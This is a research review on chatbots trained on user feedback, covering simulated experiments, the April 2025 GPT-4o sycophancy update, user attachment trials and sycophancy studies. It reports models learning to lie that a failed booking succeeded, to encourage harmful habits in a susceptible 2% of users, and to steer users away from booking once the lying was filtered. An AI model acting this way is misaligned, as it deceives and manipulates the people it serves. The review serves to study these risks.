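Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and simulated the users with another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

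The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user tells a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful habit he wants to indulge. In the second, a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. In the third, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users ask politically loaded questions. Conversations were one or two turns long.

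Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy-style chatbot learned to encourage the habit, and the booking assistant learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. The political chatbot, which already often agreed with users, began to endorse even extreme views. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these experiments, the model quickly learned the best-rated behaviour, even though the method explored only by random sampling and that behaviour was often the opposite of what safety training had taught. This was apparently because small steps toward the behaviour already earned better ratings. The results give some reason to doubt the objection that real learners may never find such strategies.

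Only the advice conversations resemble the courting example in which influence brings a later benefit. In these conversations, a simulated user who took the harmful step had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore earn higher ratings by changing what the user did, and it learned to leave out the step's drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the user already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot learned to satisfy a bad preference and did not need to create one.

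### Singling out the susceptible 2%

Real users are unlikely to all reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations with a mixed population of simulated users, in which most rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Background text at the start of each conversation described the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. An appendix reports the same result when the background gave other clues and did not call anyone gullible.

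The covariance result helps to explain why such a small share was enough. It applies separately to each conversation $x$. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, the rewards from the 98% who favored sound advice would outweigh those from the others, and encouragement would disappear. When the text reveals which group a user belongs to, training can reinforce sound advice for one group and encouragement for the other. Williams and colleagues observe that paid annotation is less prone to this problem, because a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. A companion with months of stored conversation has a great deal of information about its user.

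Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly detected the change. Even when every user in training was susceptible, models often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference.

The team tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training total, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter caught less easily than the lying.

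### What simulated users leave open

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so their experiments show what a chatbot learns if such people exist, supply enough ratings and reveal themselves in what they write. The experiments don't measure how many real users are like that. Williams and colleagues reasonably answer that a very small minority would be enough, but real ratings are also sparse and noisy, which might make a rare pattern harder to detect. The experiments also didn't simulate lasting effects on users, so they show how rewards change a chatbot's behaviour but not how users' preferences might change afterwards.

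Williams and colleagues did not repeat the work with real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. As human evidence, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on people's feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. They consider this a conservative guide to what user feedback might do, since a model has more difficulty exploiting an annotator it knows nothing about. However, being misled about facts or code differs greatly, in both stakes and subject matter, from becoming attached to a companion.

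They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps to see whether a longer horizon made the manipulation worse. The manipulation did not get significantly worse, but training at that length was unstable, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would do.

### A companion app that optimised for engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that optimised for engagement among real users of Chai, a companion app where people talk to chatbot characters. The researchers trained a reward model on signals drawn automatically from conversations. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies and the system discarded the low-scoring ones, a form of best-of-N selection. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more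 than 30% for a model with 6 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that companies already optimise for engagement.

Because users were split between versions of the chatbot, this is good evidence that selecting for engagement makes people talk longer and return more often. It is much weaker evidence about why, since coherence, entertainment, flattery and displays of affection would all lengthen conversations. A researcher could learn more by coding the selected and discarded replies for relationship-seeking behaviour, which would repeat the covariance test with engagement as the reward.

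### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a mass-market product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

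User approval influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

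OpenAI's case resembles the simulated experiments fairly closely. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more agreeable, standard evaluations looked good, and people liked the result at first. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. That would be consistent with a model that adapts its agreement to each user, but it is far from showing that the model singled out vulnerable people.

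OpenAI was right to say only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because the update changed several things at once. The same problem affects trends across released products, including the trend in relationship-seeking that the steering-vector researchers trace across 100 models.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like other long-term measures, this could also reward attachment.

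### Withdrawal, protest and return

The restored version of GPT-4o stayed in use until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from its consumer apps. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint among users on Reddit. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using it (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company soon restored it for all paying customers (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*), and Altman said that GPT-5 would get a "warmer" personality.

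Altman attributed the protest to both attachment and practical disruption. In remarks quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he said that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows".

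The posts show a similar mixture. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as companionship, 13% expressed practical dependence, and 6% expressed both. Many others objected to losing the right to choose. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. Around 15% were about OpenAI's conduct, and nearly as many were about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Posts under a campaign hashtag come from the people who care most, so these shares do not describe GPT-4o's users in general.

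OpenAI had already rolled back the most flattering update before the protest, and people also protest when companies remove tools they know well, so the protest does not prove that approval training had produced a model people couldn't give up. Some of what users missed may not have been specific to GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy and rejected it. The paper suggests reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained both when the assistant was too affirming and when it turned cold, which they attribute partly to companies offering a single default role to people who want different things.

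### GPT-4o since its return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after a six-month reprieve, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, because it was no longer the default for most people and only paying customers could select it. *Wired* reported that a petition to keep the model had gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

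Fortune (2026) reported that some users tried to rebuild their companion through the API, the service that lets developers run OpenAI's models in their own software. According to National Herald, critics found the API version worse at conversation than the one tuned for ChatGPT. OpenAI is ending API access too, and scheduled the earliest version, from May 2024, to close on 23 October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. In the same month campaigners asked the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of the main model on 14 January 2027.

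*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports a similar protest in November 2026 over the planned retirement of GPT-5.6, whose fans considered its replacement inferior. If users mourn one model after another, their reaction may be due more to familiarity, and less to GPT-4o's particular training, than the first protest suggested.

### When changed users rate the next model

OpenAI wrote that some paying customers had said they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and that this feedback "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Model release notes* state that the still later GPT-5.3 Instant also directly reflects user feedback on tone and conversational flow.

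This could create a second feedback loop. In the first loop, a model learns from ratings and becomes more agreeable. In the second, people who have used the agreeable model for months would come to like agreement more, and their ratings would train its successor. The reward gap $\Delta$ would grow from one generation to the next because the earlier model had changed the raters' preferences.

This would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, one round of training at $\beta = 1$ with a gap of 0.5 raised agreement from 20% to 29%. A second round of the same training would raise it to 40% if users hadn't changed, and to 45% if using the first model had widened their gap to 0.7. Even then, most of the increase would come from further training on the same preferences, so increasingly agreeable models would not show that users had changed.

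The mix of users could also change. If people who dislike flattery leave, the remaining users will rate flattery higher on average, even if nobody's taste has changed. And the customers who defended GPT-4o's warmth may have liked warmth long before they used the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Attachment could therefore also influence which models stay available, with no reward model involved.

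The main studies each leave out part of the loop in which a model changes users' preferences and then learns from the changed preferences. Shapira and colleagues hold raters' preferences fixed. Williams and colleagues retrain over many rounds, but their simulated users apply the same rule every time. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender kept learning from users whose interests it had shifted, but the researchers wrote the rule for that shift. OpenAI's statements show that feedback from one model's users passes to the next model, but not whether the first model had changed what those users wanted.

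Measuring the loop would take a two-stage experiment. Researchers would first randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable chatbot for some months and have everyone, including those who stopped using it, rate the same set of reply pairs before and after. They would then train one reward model on each group's later ratings and compare the gaps. If the gap was larger for the group with the more agreeable chatbot, they would train a new model on each reward model to measure how much of the change in people carries over to the next generation of models.

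## What did four weeks with relationship-seeking AI do to people?

The randomised trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes close to the first stage of that experiment. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, ran the trial with colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. About 2,000 people talked to their assigned chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the team asked them before and after how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI. The team has since revised the paper, slightly changing some estimates and the number of participants, which went from 2,026 to 2,028.

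### Setting the dose

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the text takes the form of long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. A positive $\lambda$ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative one makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves its behavior unchanged. The team applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with $\lambda$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

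To find $v$, the team had three language models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure. Training then adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding replies more likely. The method is a variant of preference optimisation, but the preferred replies were chosen to fit the researchers' description, not users' opinions. The trial therefore tests how relationship-seeking behaviour affects people, not whether training on users' ratings produces that behaviour.

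Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. The team tested this by simulating users who asked for a change of manner partway through a conversation. When these users asked for less warmth, chatbots with written instructions dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point, though the team tested it at ±1.5, beyond the doses in the trial. The unsteered model shifted by 4.2 points, so participants at dose zero could to some extent have chosen how warm their chatbot was. The main results therefore compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

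A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose and that the replies stayed coherent. Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests held steady within the range used in the trial, but sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Other researchers found a similar link in five models they trained to be warmer, which were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). Participants at higher doses probably also had a chatbot that agreed with them more, so the trial can't separate the effect of its affection from that of its agreement.

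### Four weeks of short conversations

The participants were a census-representative sample of UK adults. Each kept the same dose throughout. The team also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot could draw on the person's earlier conversations. Daily conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes, pay was fixed, and 89% of participants completed the study.

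In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and returned a month later to answer the closing questions. The team did not randomise people between the two studies, so differences in the results may partly reflect who took part in each.

The table shows the average difference, in points on scales from 0 to 100, between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

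| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Likeability | +7.40 |
| Engagingness | +5.44 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 |

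Every difference except the one in helpfulness is statistically significant.

Memory had much less effect than the dose. Of the people whose chatbot had memory, 84% thought it was personalised, against 33% of those whose chatbot had none. Yet memory did not change how much people liked the chatbot, and it moved the friend-or-tool rating by only 3 points. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised even when they weren't, which may have hidden some of memory's effect. Kirk and her co-authors had expected, in their paper on socioaffective alignment, that personalisation would help make exchanges with an AI feel like a relationship. The results from a month of short conversations support that idea only weakly, though months of stored history might have a different effect.

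### Liking faded, but only half of the change was fatigue

After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points.

Ratings of relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of the warmth, while ratings of relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, that makes a fall of about 3.2 points and a rise of about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing in the ratings gap came from people liking the relationship-avoiding chatbots more. Habituation explains the fall but not the rise, which may have happened because people came to appreciate a chatbot that kept to the subject, or just got used to its manner.

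Participants judged the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful, and those judgements didn't change significantly over the month. They do seem to have changed their minds about how pleasant the chatbots were to talk to.

The researchers conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use in training, overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking later on. The gap in engagingness ratings in favour of relationship-seeking was nearly three times as large after first conversations as it was among experienced users. Training on experienced users' ratings would still push a model towards relationship-seeking, but less strongly. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

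Emotional topics showed a similar pattern. People who discussed them initially found their chatbot about 2.7 points more engaging than people who discussed politics, but the gap shrank by 0.22 points per session. Averaged over the month, emotional conversations were no more engaging than political ones, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful.

### Wanting, and the sadness of the last week

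The researchers measured attachment mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. They also used it as a proxy for wanting, though an imperfect one, because people can be sad to lose something they merely like.

Distress was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose for everyone by 1.92 points per week, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Attachment may have grown unnoticed until the loss was near, or the question may have meant something different in week four, when the ending was real. Researchers could test this by giving participants different end dates and checking whether distress rises with length of use or as the end approaches. This doubt applies less to the 6-point difference between the groups, because it is averaged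 over all four weeks.

As participants became more distressed about parting from the AI, they felt less understood by it. Their ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.70 points per week overall, and faster at higher doses. The researchers point out that in a good human relationship, the early excitement also fades while attachment deepens, but understanding and connection usually grow.

Emotional topics raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.61 points over the month, three times the effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot. The gap in reliance between emotional and political topics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with self-disclosure more than doubled. But emotional topics had no significant effect on separation distress, so people can apparently come to rely on a chatbot for advice about their lives without being much sadder to leave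 it.

After four weeks, people's intention to seek AI companionship, social interaction or emotional support in future was 5.83 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46), after adjusting for their answers before the trial. This is the result most directly relevant to drift. Emotional topics raised this intention by 7.37 points. In the single-conversation study, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on it a month later (0.63 points, $p = 0.476$).

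Participants were randomly assigned a dose within each study, so the 5.83 and the 0.63 are both sound estimates for the people in their own study. They were not randomly assigned between the studies, but different recruitment could explain the contrast only if the people who signed up for a month responded differently to a warm chatbot. Starting out keener on AI would not be enough. Timing is a bigger problem than the lack of randomisation between studies, because the four-week group answered just after their last sessions, while the single-conversation group answered a month after their only one. The contrast could mean that repeated exposure is needed, or that the effect of any conversation wears off within a month.

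### Saying goodbye

People sometimes misreport their feelings, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Because the pay was fixed, participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

Forty-four per cent of participants chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 points against 35.9). In the single-conversation study, 28% said goodbye. The difference between the studies fits growing attachment, but these are raw rates and the team didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, so differences in recruitment could also explain it.

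In the randomised comparison, relationship-seeking chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over doses ($p = 0.389$). Goodbyes tended to increase with the dose and were most common at moderately positive doses, but they were also common at the coldest dose. The researchers suggest that people were curious to see how a very formal chatbot would handle a farewell. Consistent with this, nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other doses. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, a goodbye can express curiosity as well as attachment, which makes the overall rate of 44% harder to interpret.

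### The most attractive dose was a moderate one

Liking, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of around 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers compare this pattern to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The researchers tested only five levels, so the position of the peak is approximate.

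The drop at high doses suggests that people resist a chatbot that is too warm, but the dose they liked best was also about the dose that made them most attached. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to maximise ratings would avoid the extreme version but still settle close to the point of greatest attachment, even without aiming for attachment.

To see where real products fall on this curve, the team gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median 2025 model scored about the same as the steered Llama would at a dose of 0.27, between the unsteered model and the most attractive dose. In an earlier test with a different automated grader, one unit of dose raised Llama's score by 2.39 points. If the two graders'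 scores are comparable, the median model would move from 0.27 to 0.5 in about seven months at the current trend.

The match is based on an automated grader's scores for single replies. Nobody in the trial talked to any of those models, and two models with equal scores might affect people differently over a month. The trial also mainly compared relationship-seeking chatbots with deliberately cold ones, at average doses of about 0.75 and −0.75. Someone choosing between two popular assistants would probably see a smaller difference.

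### Four profiles, and what the number needed to harm counts

Average trends don't show whether the same person wants the chatbot more while liking it less, because ratings could fall among some people while distress rises among others. So the researchers estimated two slopes for each participant, one for liking, based on daily ratings of engagingness and likeability, and one for wanting, based on weekly separation distress. They sorted people by whether each slope was positive or negative. The shares below come from the first version of the paper.

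| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% (aligned engagement) | 12.7% (satiation) |
| Liking fell | 23.4% (dependency) | 19.1% (aligned disengagement) |

In the revised version, the dependency share is 23.0%.

The dependency profile counts only the direction of each slope, so someone whose distress rose by a fraction of a point is grouped with someone who became miserable. Distress also rose in the final week for the sample as a whole, and the statistical model pulls each person's slope towards the average, so people whose own answers show no clear trend will tend to count as wanting more. In the first version's figures, 68.2% of people had rising wanting and 42.5% had falling liking. If the two were unrelated, 29% of people would show both. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting moved together more often than expected by chance. That nearly a quarter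 of participants fit the profile is therefore not in itself evidence that liking and wanting diverged.

The comparison between randomised groups is more informative, and the researchers express it as a number needed to harm. This epidemiological measure is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk, so a smaller number means a larger effect. If 25% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, the difference is 0.05 and the number needed to harm is 20.

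In the revised paper, there was one additional person with the dependency profile for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, or about 4.3 in every hundred. There was one for every 11, or about 9 in every hundred, among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The first version of the paper gave 20 and 12 for these comparisons. For emotional versus political topics alone, the estimate changed from one additional person per 28 to one per 23.

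The "harm" here is a pattern in people's ratings. The first version's figures imply that about 18% of the people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot had the dependency profile, compared with about 26% of those in the most companion-like condition. Daily chats about policy with a formal chatbot are unlikely to have made nearly one in five people dependent, so the profile must include much ordinary variation, such as boredom combined with a little sadness that the study was ending. The 8-point difference is still an effect of the treatment. The team also compared how far wanting outran liking in each person, and the companion-like conditions again produced larger gaps.

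*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes the pattern as "addiction-like". The paper reporting the trial gives two reasons to be more careful. Severe dependence involves carrying on despite harm, which the trial did not find, and stronger doses of an addictive substance usually deepen dependence, whereas the strongest dose in the trial put people off. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) covers a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that the bonds could be personally meaningful, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

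### A lift in mood and no gain in health

Before and after the month, participants filled in established questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The team combined the answers into a score for emotional health and a score for social health, and measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. In the revised paper, the effect was 0.00 SD on emotional health, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and 0.04 SD on social health, compared with −0.02 and 0.05 in the first version. The revised interval rules out all but very small average effects on emotional health in either direction. Relationship-seeking could still have harmed a few people, and the average doesn't show how many might have crossed a clinical cut-off.

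People's mood right after a conversation was 2.89 points more positive with a relationship-seeking chatbot, adjusting for their mood beforehand. This benefit shrank by 0.12 points per session, while the slight decline with relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant.

The topic mattered a little more than the dose. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD in the revised paper and 0.09 in the first version. But compared with people who had just one conversation, those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off (by 0.09 SD in the revised paper and 0.16 in the first version). The researchers therefore describe the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity and not a direct harm. The comparison with the single-conversation group is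 between two studies, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised difference between topics.

The researchers suspect that heavy use could do damage by crowding out healthier activities, but the trial was poorly suited to detect that. Even at 10 minutes a day, twenty conversations take little more than three hours in a month, which leaves plenty of time for friends and sleep. The lack of an average effect here is therefore little reassurance for someone who talks to a companion for three hours every evening.

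### Is this preference drift?

The trial gives good evidence that the chatbots' behaviour caused a difference in people's preferences. The team randomly assigned people to chatbots, and four weeks later those with relationship-seeking chatbots were more inclined to seek AI companionship than those with relationship-avoiding ones. It is less certain how much of this difference came from relationship-seeking chatbots raising the desire for companionship and how much came from relationship-avoiding ones lowering it. People in the four-week trial ended with a stronger desire for AI companionship than people in the single-conversation study, which suggests that at least some of the difference was a rise, but the team did not randomise this comparison either.

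It is not known whether the change lasts, because the researchers asked about it at the end of the month and did not follow up. An intention that faded two weeks after the last conversation would not be drift in the sense of a lasting change. The researchers also recorded only what people said they intended, and did not observe whether they went on to use AI companions.

The change may also have come through beliefs. Relationship-seeking raised people's belief that AI is conscious and has feelings by 4.93 points, though most remained sceptical. It had no such effect in the single-conversation study. Someone who comes to think of AI as more like a friend might plan to seek its company even though what she wants from friends hasn't changed. In the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, that would still count as a change in her reward parameter, but a developer might respond to it differently,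 for instance by making the chatbot clearer about what it is.

The evidence that wanting increased is stronger than the evidence that it diverged from liking. Over the month as a whole, people with relationship-seeking chatbots liked them more and were sadder to part from them, so liking and wanting were both higher. The evidence for a divergence is that the liking advantage shrank over the month while distress at parting rose. The fall in the liking advantage is well supported, with more than 37,000 ratings behind it, but the rise in distress rests on four weekly measurements, the last of which coincided with the end of the study. The researchers measured the intention to seek companionship only before and after the month, so it can't show whether wanting and liking diverged along the way.

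After adjustment for the treatments, people who were already heavy users of AI scored 19.9 points higher on the intention to seek AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. This difference was more than three times the effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot. A survey that found a strong desire for AI companionship among frequent users would mostly reflect such differences, some of which may have existed before those people used chatbots. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, so other chatbots may already have influenced their preferences before the trial.

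The researchers ran 104 tests for groups that were especially sensitive to the most companion-like condition, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Lonelier people found the chatbots less engaging but were keener to seek AI companionship afterwards, whichever kind of chatbot they had used. Trials usually have much less power to detect differences between groups than to detect an overall effect, so a vulnerable minority could still exist.

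These results suggest that when users changed by AI help train the next model, the effect depends heavily on which signal the developer uses. Relationship-seeking AI lost some of its ratings advantage as people gained experience, so training on experienced users' ratings should push the next model towards relationship-seeking less strongly than training on new users' ratings. Selecting for return visits could instead strengthen that push, because people's desire for AI company grew. The trial could not test this in ordinary use, because participants were paid to come back.

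## Does steady affirmation change how people value human company?

The month-long trial could not separate the effect of a chatbot's warmth from that of its agreement, but other experiments have varied agreement alone. Several also asked people how they felt about talking to friends, partners and relatives. The month-long trial covered this only through general questionnaires on loneliness and social connection.

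### What one affirming conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when a chatbot answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you."

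Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models affirm users. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, counting only replies that took an explicit stance. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these two results and a 48-point gap on general advice questions. The general questions offer the fairest comparison because human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of them, while the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the posts were chosen for that verdict.

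The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or took the readers' side. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants were told a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o.

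The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
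| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three items: apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing something about oneself. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had opinions about them.

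Agreement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone made no significant difference to either. This may not hold for a month with a chatbot that claims to have feelings, which is a much stronger treatment than a chatty written reply. People trusted the reply more when told that a human had written it, but the affirmation swayed them about equally either way.

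The comparison group makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the second chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

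The word "dependence" in the paper's title is based on a question about how likely people were to use the chatbot again for similar problems. Their answers show that they intended to return, but not that they would still want to use the chatbot after they stopped liking it, because these participants also rated the affirming replies more highly.

### A neutral chatbot and three weeks of advice

Five preregistered studies between January and April 2026, with 3,075 participants in total, added the missing neutral comparison. (In a preregistered study, researchers record their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data.) All the chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had written instructions to affirm the user. The neutral one answered without instructions about what stance to take, and a second pass then removed any validating language, because ordinary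 models already lean towards affirmation. A challenging version, used in the last two studies, added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one separates the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being criticised.

In the first of three short studies, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support were when they took a problem to an AI or to someone close to them. They tended to associate emotional support and boosts to self-esteem with the people close to them. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version gave more of both kinds of support than the neutral one. In the third, 592 people named the friend or relative they would normally consult, talked to a chatbot, and then imagined raising the same problem with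 that person. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that they would need more effort to make themselves understood by their friend or relative.

The fourth and largest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group with no chatbot. Chatbot users had four sessions a week of at least seven turns each, on personal topics they picked from a list of 16. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that affirmation could do real harm. About 84% of chatbot users finished all 12 sessions, and drop-out rates were similar across the three chatbots.

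Each week, participants reported how likely they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to the people close to them. Those with the sycophantic chatbot favoured close others by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale, which left them nearly as likely to turn to the AI as to friends and family. Their satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70. The time people spent with others did not change, and the sycophantic chatbot affected mood and emotional wellbeing no differently from the neutral or challenging one.

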